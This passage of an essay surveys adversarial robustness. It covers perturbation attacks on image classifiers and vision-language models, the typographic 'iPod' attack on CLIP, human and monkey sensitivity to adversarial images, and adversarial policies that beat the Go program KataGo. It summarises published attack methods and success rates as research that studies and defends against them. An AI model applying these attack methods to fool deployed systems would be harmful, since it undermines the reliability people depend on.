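Tolerance rises with accuracy across hundreds of published networks, even though adversarial training lowers accuracy. Itazuri and colleagues got 75.84% clean accuracy from a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and 71.52% from the same design with adversarial training. These findings are compatible because adversarial training changes what a given network learns from the same data, whereas the published networks differ in design, size and training data. Improving any of these can raise accuracy and robustness together.

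Both effects appear in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), which trained several designs on a 100-category version of ImageNet with increasing ℓ2 budgets. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Design | Parameters | Ordinary training | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 79.00% | 79.28% | 77.16% | 74.30% | 69.88% |
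| DenseNet-161 | 25.0 million | 83.30% | 83.24% | 82.16% | 81.20% | 76.26% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 82.52% | 80.02% | 78.62% | 73.86% | 66.46% |

In every row, accuracy falls as the training budget grows, by 7 points for DenseNet-161 and 16 for VGG-16. But a better design can more than make up for the loss. DenseNet-161 with a training budget of 1 is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, which has about the same number of parameters. It also classifies 69.60% of images correctly under attacks of size 1, while the ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 45.92% correctly under attacks a quarter as large.

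As the first two columns of accuracies show, training against a budget of 0.25 raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under attacks of that size from 45.92% to 73.60% without lowering its clean accuracy. DenseNet-161 gained about 21 points under attack and lost less than a tenth of a point on clean images, while VGG-16 lost 2.5 points on clean images. So some designs can become much more robust than ordinary training makes them with almost no loss of clean accuracy, much as in the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues. Clean accuracy falls once the budget gets larger.

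The four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested show the same combination at full ImageNet scale, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

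The two large networks are better on both measures, but size alone may not explain this, because the ResNet-101 also had a shorter and simpler training schedule. All four networks are presumably still less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, as is generally true of the robust ImageNet models that Bunzel catalogued.

These comparisons rule out the claim that each gain in capability adds to brittleness. They don't rule out the claim that a network could always be more accurate if it didn't also have to be robust, because a positive correlation between accuracy and robustness across networks doesn't show how much accuracy any one network would gain without that requirement.

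### Fog, sketches and new cameras

The history of natural distribution shift is simpler, and more capable models have generally done better. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of many networks on ordinary test images with their accuracy on images from a somewhat different source. Almost every network lost accuracy when the source changed, but for most shifts the two accuracies rose together along nearly a straight line, so networks that did better on the ordinary images also did better on the others. The exceptions included slides of human tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training images.

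In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks the same distorted pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with heavy noise. The best networks, most of which were trained on very large image collections, matched or beat people on most of the distortions, but they still tended to get different pictures wrong than people did.

The benefit of scale seems to have continued. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to the average failure rate of models across six tests:

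$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this formula, a model with 25 million parameters would fail about 42% of the time and one with a billion about 21%, a drop of about 13 points for each tenfold increase in size. The tests used random noise, two kinds of mask over the picture, pasted-in objects, common corruptions such as blur and fog, and drawings and other renditions. Although the title refers to adversarial robustness, none of these tests uses a network's gradients to find the most harmful small change. The result therefore describes robustness to altered or unusual images and can't be compared with an AutoAttack score. Larger models usually learn from more images as well, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from size.

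The calculation by Ford and colleagues helps explain why networks that handle noise better have gained so little resistance to attacks. For a flat decision boundary, cutting the error rate on noisy images from 10% to 1% less than doubles the distance to the nearest error. A network could therefore become excellent at handling fog and noise while its tolerance of deliberate changes rose slowly, which is roughly the pattern Linsley and colleagues measured.

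Training against attackers doesn't always help with natural shifts, either. Itazuri and colleagues tested their two ResNet-50s on ImageNet pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. The adversarially trained network got 11.08% right and the ordinary one 6.90%, probably because the first relied more on outlines than on texture. On pictures with reversed colours, the adversarially trained network got 23.26% right and the ordinary one 32.36%.

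### New abilities, new mistakes

Accuracy on ImageNet is a narrow measure of capability, since every network in these comparisons performs the same task. Newer models can perform more kinds of tasks, and a new skill may bring mistakes that older models couldn't make.

CLIP learned to read while training on captioned pictures from the web. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found units inside CLIP that responded to the same subject whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Like the black tape on the speed-limit sign, the label is visible to anyone, and making it requires no knowledge of the network's weights. Programs that play Go better than any person have similarly structured weaknesses that opponents can exploit.

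A network that couldn't read would have called the apple an apple, so in this case the weakness did come with the ability. But reading doesn't make the mistake inevitable, since people read the label and still see an apple. CLIP has to pick the one caption that best fits the whole picture, and web pictures containing the word "iPod" usually have captions about iPods, so "iPod" is a fairly sensible guess. The mistake comes from combining what the picture shows and what the writing says into one score. A system that describes pictures in sentences could report both.

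Vision-language models can do this in principle. They combine a vision encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, with a language model that uses those numbers to answer questions in text. In 2024 several teams found that such models still let misleading writing override the rest of the picture. Reading matters more for these models than it did for CLIP, because people ask them about receipts, road signs and screenshots. They can't ignore text, so they have to judge when a piece of writing is evidence about the object it is attached to. The models in those studies are now old, and the results don't show how well later ones have learned to make that judgement.

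Small perturbations still work on at least some recent vision-language models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four small open-weight models. One test aimed only to spoil the model's description of a photograph, and the other aimed to make the model describe a particular unrelated picture. A separate language model judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives the success rates for ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.20, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

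| Model | Spoil the description, 0.05 | Force a chosen description, 0.05 | Force a chosen description, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision 3.2, 2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM, 7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Attackers can make a model's description wrong much more easily than they can choose what it says. Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions no longer matched the picture in 93% of cases, but attackers could almost never get the description they wanted. In one example, Granite-Vision described a photograph of a military tank as "an ambulance". The test paired unrelated pictures at random, so an attacker who only needed to turn one vehicle into another would probably succeed more often.

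The first column of results probably exaggerates the weakness. Two accurate descriptions of one photograph can mention different things, and a strict judge may count that as a success for the attacker. Even the smallest budget, 0.05 (about 13/255), is more than three times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. A careful viewer might notice some changes of this size, though Zini and colleagues regard them as imperceptible. But raising the budget hardly increased the success rate, which suggests smaller changes would also have worked on many photographs.

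Their attack used only the vision encoder, which makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the 3-billion one, so a developer can make a vision-language model far better at reasoning and answering questions without changing the part an attacker needs to fool. Zini and colleagues didn't attack the larger version, and a stronger language model might cope better with a damaged signal. Still, the result shows why the capability of a whole system is a poor guide to the robustness of its vision. Image classifiers became more tolerant as they improved, but a vision-language model's improvement may come from parts other than its vision encoder.

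Using more computation before answering may also help defend a model. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Most kinds of attack succeeded less often when the models used more computation for this step. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks. For images, they used an existing set of pictures that another team had altered to fool other chatbots, and the reasoning model got more of these right when it used more computation.

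That is encouraging, because here more capability brought more robustness without a special defence. But an image made to fool another system tests only whether the attack transfers. An attacker with access to the reasoning model's own vision encoder could build a stronger attack, as Zini and colleagues did with their four models. Extra reasoning helps most when the encoder's output still contains some evidence of what the picture shows, such as a gun barrel that makes no sense on an ambulance. If the attack has removed that evidence, the language model can't correct the mistake by reasoning longer, unless the system can examine the picture again in another way.

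## Is human vision brittle in the same way?

Human vision is the usual counterexample to the view that capable perception systems must be brittle. People recognise objects from almost any angle and in almost any light, and changing each colour value in an image by a few steps doesn't seem to confuse them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain resists a certain class of attack, a mechanism for resisting it exists and engineers can hope to copy it. They suggest that if the brain is fooled too, it may be wiser to design systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are brittle.

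Human vision is hard to test as a counterexample, because nobody can attack a brain the way researchers attack a network. PGD needs the gradient, which it computes from the network's weights. An attacker would have to estimate a brain's gradient by trial and error. Changing the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet picture one at a time, with a two-second judgement after each change, would take about 84 hours for a single step of the attack. The judgements would also be too coarse, because a person can say "cat" but can't report that the score for "cat" fell by a thousandth.

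Researchers therefore design altered images against networks and then show them to people. This can reveal only the weaknesses that people share with networks, so it can miss a lot. Nakkiran's attack, for example, nearly always fooled its target network but almost never fooled a fresh network of the same design. If the fresh network were tested only on those images, it would look almost perfectly robust, although a direct attack would easily fool it. For the same reason, every measurement of human robustness is an upper estimate.

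### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed and colleagues designed their changes to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another viewer. They gave each network a first layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail people never see. In the main test, they changed no colour value by more than 32 steps out of 255. People can notice changes of that size, but with plenty of time they would generally still name the object correctly.

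Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random high-contrast patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small extra effect becomes measurable. The short glimpse also gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked.

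Any disturbance might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the same changes flipped upside down. A flipped change is just as large but no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped changes altered the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time, whereas the original changes fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the original changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of people and categories and the same limit on the size of the changes, and puts the increase in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

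A further test allowed slightly larger changes, of up to 40 steps, and used pictures for which both available answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. People chose the attacker's category more than half the time in all three groups, so the changes steered their choices as well as interfering with recognition.

Haste may not explain all of this. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time with the cat and dog images, and the error rate was 13.5% with the original changes and 8.9% with the control. At 32 steps, some changes probably hide details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

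### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a network labels strange pictures. Many of the pictures were patterns that resemble no particular object but that AlexNet labelled with high confidence, such as an orange-yellow blob that it classified as a bagel. Most participants did better than chance in each experiment, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and machines classify such images in related ways.

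Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The original method counted a person as agreeing with the machine if that person beat chance by any margin. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, two matches were enough, and half of the people with exactly one match also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this rule would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine. They instead reported the average share of answers that matched the machine's.

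| Pictures | Labels or pictures to choose from | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random second label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

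None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on even half the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures that look like their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, the wrong labels shared the picture's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, with chance at 25%. Agreement rose to 49.8% when the wrong labels were random, evidently because people could rule out labels that didn't fit the colour or outline. In another experiment, the researchers made new static-like images that AlexNet or a ResNet-18 classified confidently, and people did no better than chance on any of them. People don't seem to share the failure of being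 confident about noise, which Salvatore and colleagues traced to a network's vast perceptual manifolds.

Together, the two papers show that people can sometimes see a trace of the pattern that a network responds to, but neither team measured how easily people can be misled. In the experiment with altered digits, Zhou and Firestone asked people which digit they would pick if they couldn't give their first impression, which assumes that they still saw the original digit.

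### Unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for that trace in conditions closer to ordinary life. They removed the time limit and cut the budget to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, a range that includes the standard benchmark budgets. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, even a slight influence from the alterations would tip the choice.

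The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each of which closes a loophole in another:

- 389 people compared a photograph of a cat altered to look more cat-like to networks with the same photograph altered to look less cat-like. They chose the first 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. The alterations might, however, simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
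- 396 people compared a photograph of something else, altered towards "cat", with a copy that carried the same alteration mirrored left to right. The shift was 5 to 7 points. Mirroring keeps the size and texture of the alteration but may make it more or less visible.
- 389 people compared two copies altered towards different categories, and were asked about each category in turn. The shift was again 5 to 7 points. A preference for the sharper or more distorted picture can't explain this, because the answer changed with the question.

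These shifts are averages over the four budgets, and the effect grew with the budget. Even at 2 steps, people in the third experiment followed the alteration 52% of the time. A network not used to design the images followed it 85.3% of the time. When people saw single altered images and had to name the object, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

So the faint patterns that dominate a network's answer also influence people, but only very slightly. In terms of the model by Tsipras and colleagues, people resemble a classifier that relies on the strong feature and uses the faint ones only when the strong one is uninformative.

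The last experiment compared alterations from two similarly accurate networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. People judged the transformer's alterations more convincing 10 to 13 points above the chance rate. The transformer's alterations followed the edges of objects in the original photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the version whose alteration had stronger edges, although this link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.16). The alterations that affect people most therefore seem to be those that change the shapes people use.

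Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that may explain why human vision is more robust. People learn from a richer stream of experience than a set of photographs, use their vision for many tasks besides naming objects, represent depth and separate objects explicitly, and have feedback connections throughout the visual cortex. The paper cites work in which making networks more like human vision in each of these ways made them more robust. If these results hold, part of the gap between people and networks comes from training and design, which engineers can change.

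### Inside a monkey's visual cortex

A person's answer comes after many stages of processing, and those stages might be less stable than the answer. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* by recording from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

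Since the researchers couldn't compute gradients for real neurons, they built a stand-in by fitting an adversarially trained network to the recorded responses. They attacked the stand-in to find alterations that should change each site's activity most, then showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each. They added the new recordings to the stand-in's training data and repeated the cycle over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the change in neural activity produced by the smallest alterations grew 2.7-fold. The attack had improved as the researchers learned more about the neurons, whose sensitivity hadn't increased, and it would presumably improve further with more data. This is the most direct evidence that transferred attacks understate biological sensitivity.

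Guo and colleagues scaled each response by how much the site normally varies from one photograph to another, so that they could compare neurons with network units. For the same ℓ2 budget, units in an ordinary ResNet-50 changed about ten times as much as the neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks changed slightly less than the neurons. On average, a budget of about 4 was enough to make a site respond to a photograph from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responds to its most preferred one. Spread evenly, that budget changes each colour value by less than 3 steps. At a budget of 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second for the altered photographs, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The smallest budget, 1, also changed the neurons' activity, but 50 people who tried to spot alterations of that size were right 51% of the time, about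 the same as guessing.

Guo and colleagues saw an apparent paradox in recognition seeming so robust when the neurons behind it are so sensitive. They suggested that recognition might be more fragile than it appears, or that a later stage might correct the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox, because one would arise only if a single neuron, or a few, represented an object category. If many neurons represent it together, a site that normally prefers pressure gauges can respond to a dog without the monkey seeing a gauge. Recognition can therefore be robust even when individual neurons are sensitive, and Guo and colleagues had not tested what the monkey recognised. In 2020 Yuan and colleagues got monkeys and people to misjudge altered faces, but with ℓ2 changes of 21 to 43, which anyone can see.

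A later experiment weakens the objection a little. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly imperceptible changes to images to control activity at small groups of neural sites, typically ten, in three macaques. They raised the activity of a chosen site by several times its normal variation while leaving its neighbours almost unchanged, and could also impose arbitrary patterns on the whole group. The effects were weaker than their model predicted, ten sites are a tiny sample of the region, and the experiment measured neural activity, not recognition. Still, the sensitivity extends to coordinated patterns across neurons, which is where Lonnqvist and colleagues expected the information about categories to be.

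Comparable measurements are harder to make in people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses models fitted to human brain scans, and describes the effect of targeted perturbations on real human brain responses as unknown.

### Attacks designed with a robust network

The strongest effect on human judgement comes from changing the network used to design the attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They ran PGD on each network to alter photographs from nine categories, such as dogs, frogs, crabs and insects. 119 people saw the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and picked one of the nine categories.

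The researchers focused on budgets up to 30. Spread evenly, a change of 30 shifts each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimate that random changes of up to 30 don't affect what people recognise. Alterations of up to 30 from the ordinary network also had almost no effect on people. But with alterations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category when the alteration budget was 30.

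The researchers could also choose what people would see. When they aimed the alteration at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category at the same budget achieved nothing, so the network had found a far more economical route. The result didn't depend much on the starting picture:

| Starting picture | People who chose the target category |
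|---|---|
| Photographs from the same collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same categories from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo describe these results as "wormholes", short passages from almost any picture to a very different category.

To compare people with a network on equal terms, they also tested a second network with the same design and training as the guide network but a different random start. Testing the guide network itself would have been unfair because the attacker had its gradients. The second network, like the human viewers, saw only images designed to attack the guide network. People needed about twice as large a change as the second network did for the same amount of disruption. This advantage is real but much smaller than the gap between people and ordinary networks.

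Attacks made with networks trained at budgets of 1 and 10 worked less well on people, so more robustness didn't steadily bring a network closer to human vision. Later work supports the general finding that robust networks make better guides. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Prince and others controlled neurons in monkeys more strongly with adversarially trained models than with ordinary ones.

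### Fooled, or shown something else?

If 90% of viewers no longer see a dog in an altered picture, people may share the networks' weakness and only need a larger change to be fooled. Or the picture may no longer show a dog, in which case the viewers are right. Elsayed and colleagues noted in 2018 that if the correct answer is whatever people say, then by definition people cannot be fooled. They therefore treated the judgment of people with unlimited time as correct, and counted a hurried answer as a mistake if it differed.

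Limited viewing time is a less convincing explanation for the wormholes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Even 800 milliseconds is brief, but if the alterations depended on haste, their effect should have started to fade.

A budget of 30 is also large enough to change what a picture shows. At the typical distance between photographs, it is enough to replace about 5% of a picture with part of another, a square roughly 50 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Guo and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues, point out that with an ℓ2 budget above 20 anyone can mislead people by pasting in an object, with no model of vision. The robust network's changes are subtler than pasting, since they also make people stop seeing the original animal. They may be more like the few well-placed lines with which a caricaturist turns a dog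 into a frog. Choosing those lines takes knowledge of how people see, but few would say that someone who sees a frog in the finished drawing is mistaken.

The design of the experiment makes the two explanations hard to separate. It pools answers from several people, so it finds changes that work on people in general, and when nearly every viewer gives the new answer, there are no differing answers to show that it is wrong. An alteration that fooled one person and no one else would be a clear error, but finding one would require designing images to fool that person individually. Reznik and colleagues discuss this possibility, which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised in 2015, and their data show why it matters. Their four robust classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on images designed to expose them, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to expose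 other classifiers. Part of that difference is built into the design, but people have only ever been tested on images aimed at something else.

Mathematics also gives reason to suspect that human vision has hidden weaknesses. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the argument of Ford and colleagues, which links errors on noisy images to nearby adversarial errors, applies to human as well as artificial classifiers. But it concerns images that a viewer consistently gets wrong, and many human mistakes are lapses of attention that the same person wouldn't repeat. This is why Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo included plain circles and triangles to measure how often people answer at random. Lapses can happen on any image, so they don't define a region of wrong answers into which an attacker could push a photograph.

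The sizes of the changes support treating human vision as a counterexample. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, used in full on every colour value, is an ℓ2 change of about 6. The wormholes began to draw people towards a chosen category at about 9, and the dramatic effects came at 30. At the benchmark's scale, the best-documented effect on people with time to look is a shift of a few percentage points in their choices between two nearly identical pictures. Tiny images seem to be a partial exception, judging by how people labelled the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

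If accuracy depended on the faint patterns that ordinary networks use, an attack that reversed those patterns would mislead every accurate viewer, as it does in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. But attacks from ordinary networks barely changed people's judgements, even at a budget of 30, so people recognise everyday objects without depending on the same patterns. Networks might still need them to outdo people, for example at telling apart a thousand fine-grained ImageNet categories, and the brain might use fragile patterns of its own that no network shares. The monkey recordings make that second possibility hard to dismiss, but so far nobody has made an unhurried person confidently misidentify a clear photograph by altering it in a barely visible way.

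### Flashing lights and false beaks

Human and animal vision fails badly in other ways. About one in 4,000 people has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering light or bold moving stripes can set off a seizure. In December 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*, in which red and blue light alternated about twelve times a second, sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital. Broadcasting guidelines in several countries now limit flashes to about three per second. Someone could trigger such a seizure on purpose, but the flicker is impossible to miss, and the seizure happens because the visual system's response gets out of control, not because the person mistakes one object for another.

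Animals also misjudge signals that are stronger than any they would meet in nature. Biologists call such signals supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In the 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, whose colour and bumpy glass resemble an oversized female.

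The rod and the bottle are closer to the tape on the speed-limit sign than to an imperceptible perturbation, because they are large, visible and easy to build without any knowledge of the animal's brain. A chick in its nest never meets a banded red rod, so a simple rule like "peck at the long red thing" works almost every time, much as counting bright pixels picks out most of the 8s among tidy handwritten digits. A chick that also checked for a head and a pair of eyes would be harder to fool, but it would need a more capable visual system. Here the brittleness comes from recognising too little, which is the reverse of the price argument, in which networks are brittle because they pick up every faint pattern.

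## Must every sufficiently capable system have exploitable failures?

Gull chicks peck at a striped rod because they see too crudely, but crudeness can't explain why opponents also beat programs that play the board game Go better than any person. To argue that every capable system has exploitable failures, one has to show more than that a failing input exists. It also matters how close that input is to ordinary ones, how much effort it takes to find, and whether a designer can permanently repair the failure.

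### Weak players that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

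Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with old, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as they began to win. They could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights or gradients, and in the games they could only place stones or pass, like any player.

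The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the corrected KataGo, which exploited a different weakness. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

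This ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, it won 72% of 50 games. A search that large would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, who can capture the small group inside the ring in time. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, including one in which he gave the bot nine free stones.

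Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play takes far too much computation. The ring attack took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, though they had expected self-play to remove the weak spots that are easy to find. The failure is still avoidable in principle. Under rules that forbid repeated positions and rule out ties, one side can force a win, so a program that played that side perfectly would never lose.

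### Three attempts at repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start some self-play games from positions with rings on the board. KataGo has done this since December 2022, at first in 0.08% of games and later in a few tenths of a percent. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the network and the network then learned to beat that attacker. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the ring weakness came from the convolutional design. The table shows how well newly trained attackers did against each defence.

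| Defence | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attack's training computation, relative to the target's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| Ring positions, one year | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Ring positions, one year | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
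| Ring positions, one year | "Gift" attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Ring positions, 1.4 years | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Ring positions, 1.4 years | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack from the final round | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
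| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The original attack appears as 10% here because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation than Wang and colleagues had.

Each defence worked well against attacks that already existed. After five months of training on ring positions, KataGo at 32 visits won all 50 of its games against the original attacker. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits. Retraining the attacker restored most of its success each time, often with little extra computing. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network had learned from an earlier one and needed about 293 more chip-days (days of computing on a single graphics chip), while the network it beat had taken about 41,500. The 467% figure for the transformer is misleading because the transformer had a short training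 run of 563 chip-days and the figure includes all the computing used to train the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took about 409 chip-days.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The attack that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against the nine-round network won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. On average, attackers also needed more training to beat a defended network. Still, an amateur can almost always avoid the blunders behind all these losses.

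The nine-round network became more robust but lost some ordinary skill. The undefended network it started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless hold that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust play. They had accepted some loss of strength by devoting 18% of the training games to playing an attacker. KataGo's developers devoted a far smaller share, and their networks kept getting stronger, though they became at most partly robust.

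### Why rings are hard to learn

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. To tell whether a group is safe, a player has to count the empty points next to it. Wu thinks the network learned a simple way of doing this, in which counts are passed between neighbouring stones. On a ring, the same count could travel all the way round and be counted again. He estimated that a rule of this kind works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident in the broad account, which attributes the failure to both convolutional networks and the scarcity of rings in self-play. The vision transformer also failed, which is evidence against the role of convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only ever meets its own style of play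 may never explore certain positions.

In a later comment, on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why training on examples of rings hasn't solved the problem. Rings vary in size, the number of empty points around them, the state of the group inside and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Training covers too few of them for the network to learn a general rule, and an attacker needs to find only one that the network gets wrong.

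The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. Go forbids players from repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo gives away two stones that it could normally recapture at once, but the attacker has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in such positions don't change when the rule changes. The rule makes no difference in almost every game, so the network has learned to ignore it.

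So KataGo fails because a simple rule is nearly always good enough, and the exceptions hardly ever come up in its training. It doesn't fail by being too sensitive to faint clues, as the argument that brittleness comes with capability would predict. Its failures also don't resemble ordinary play the way an adversarial photograph resembles the original, since a game that ends with a huge captured ring looks strange to any Go player.

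Later work shows that a better design can improve both skill and robustness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with transformer layers between the convolutional ones. The mixed network won 60.9% of games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one. Starting from 24 positions with rings already on the board, the original ring attacker beat the mixed network 23.9% of the time and the convolutional one 70.4% of the time. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also looked safe until they trained a new attacker against it.

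Outside contributors trained stronger KataGo networks, released in March and April 2026, so the published win rates may not describe the current program. But KataGo's strength ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and the ring attack succeeded against a program that was already far ahead on that measure.

### A record that no record player can play

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "Contracrostipunctus", in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), gives a general argument that some failures are unavoidable. A Crab owns a record player that can supposedly reproduce any sound. The Tortoise brings him a record called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1", and its vibrations shake the machine to pieces. The Crab buys better and better players, and the Tortoise makes a new record that destroys each one. A poor player wouldn't break, but only because it can't reproduce the sounds that would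 destroy it.

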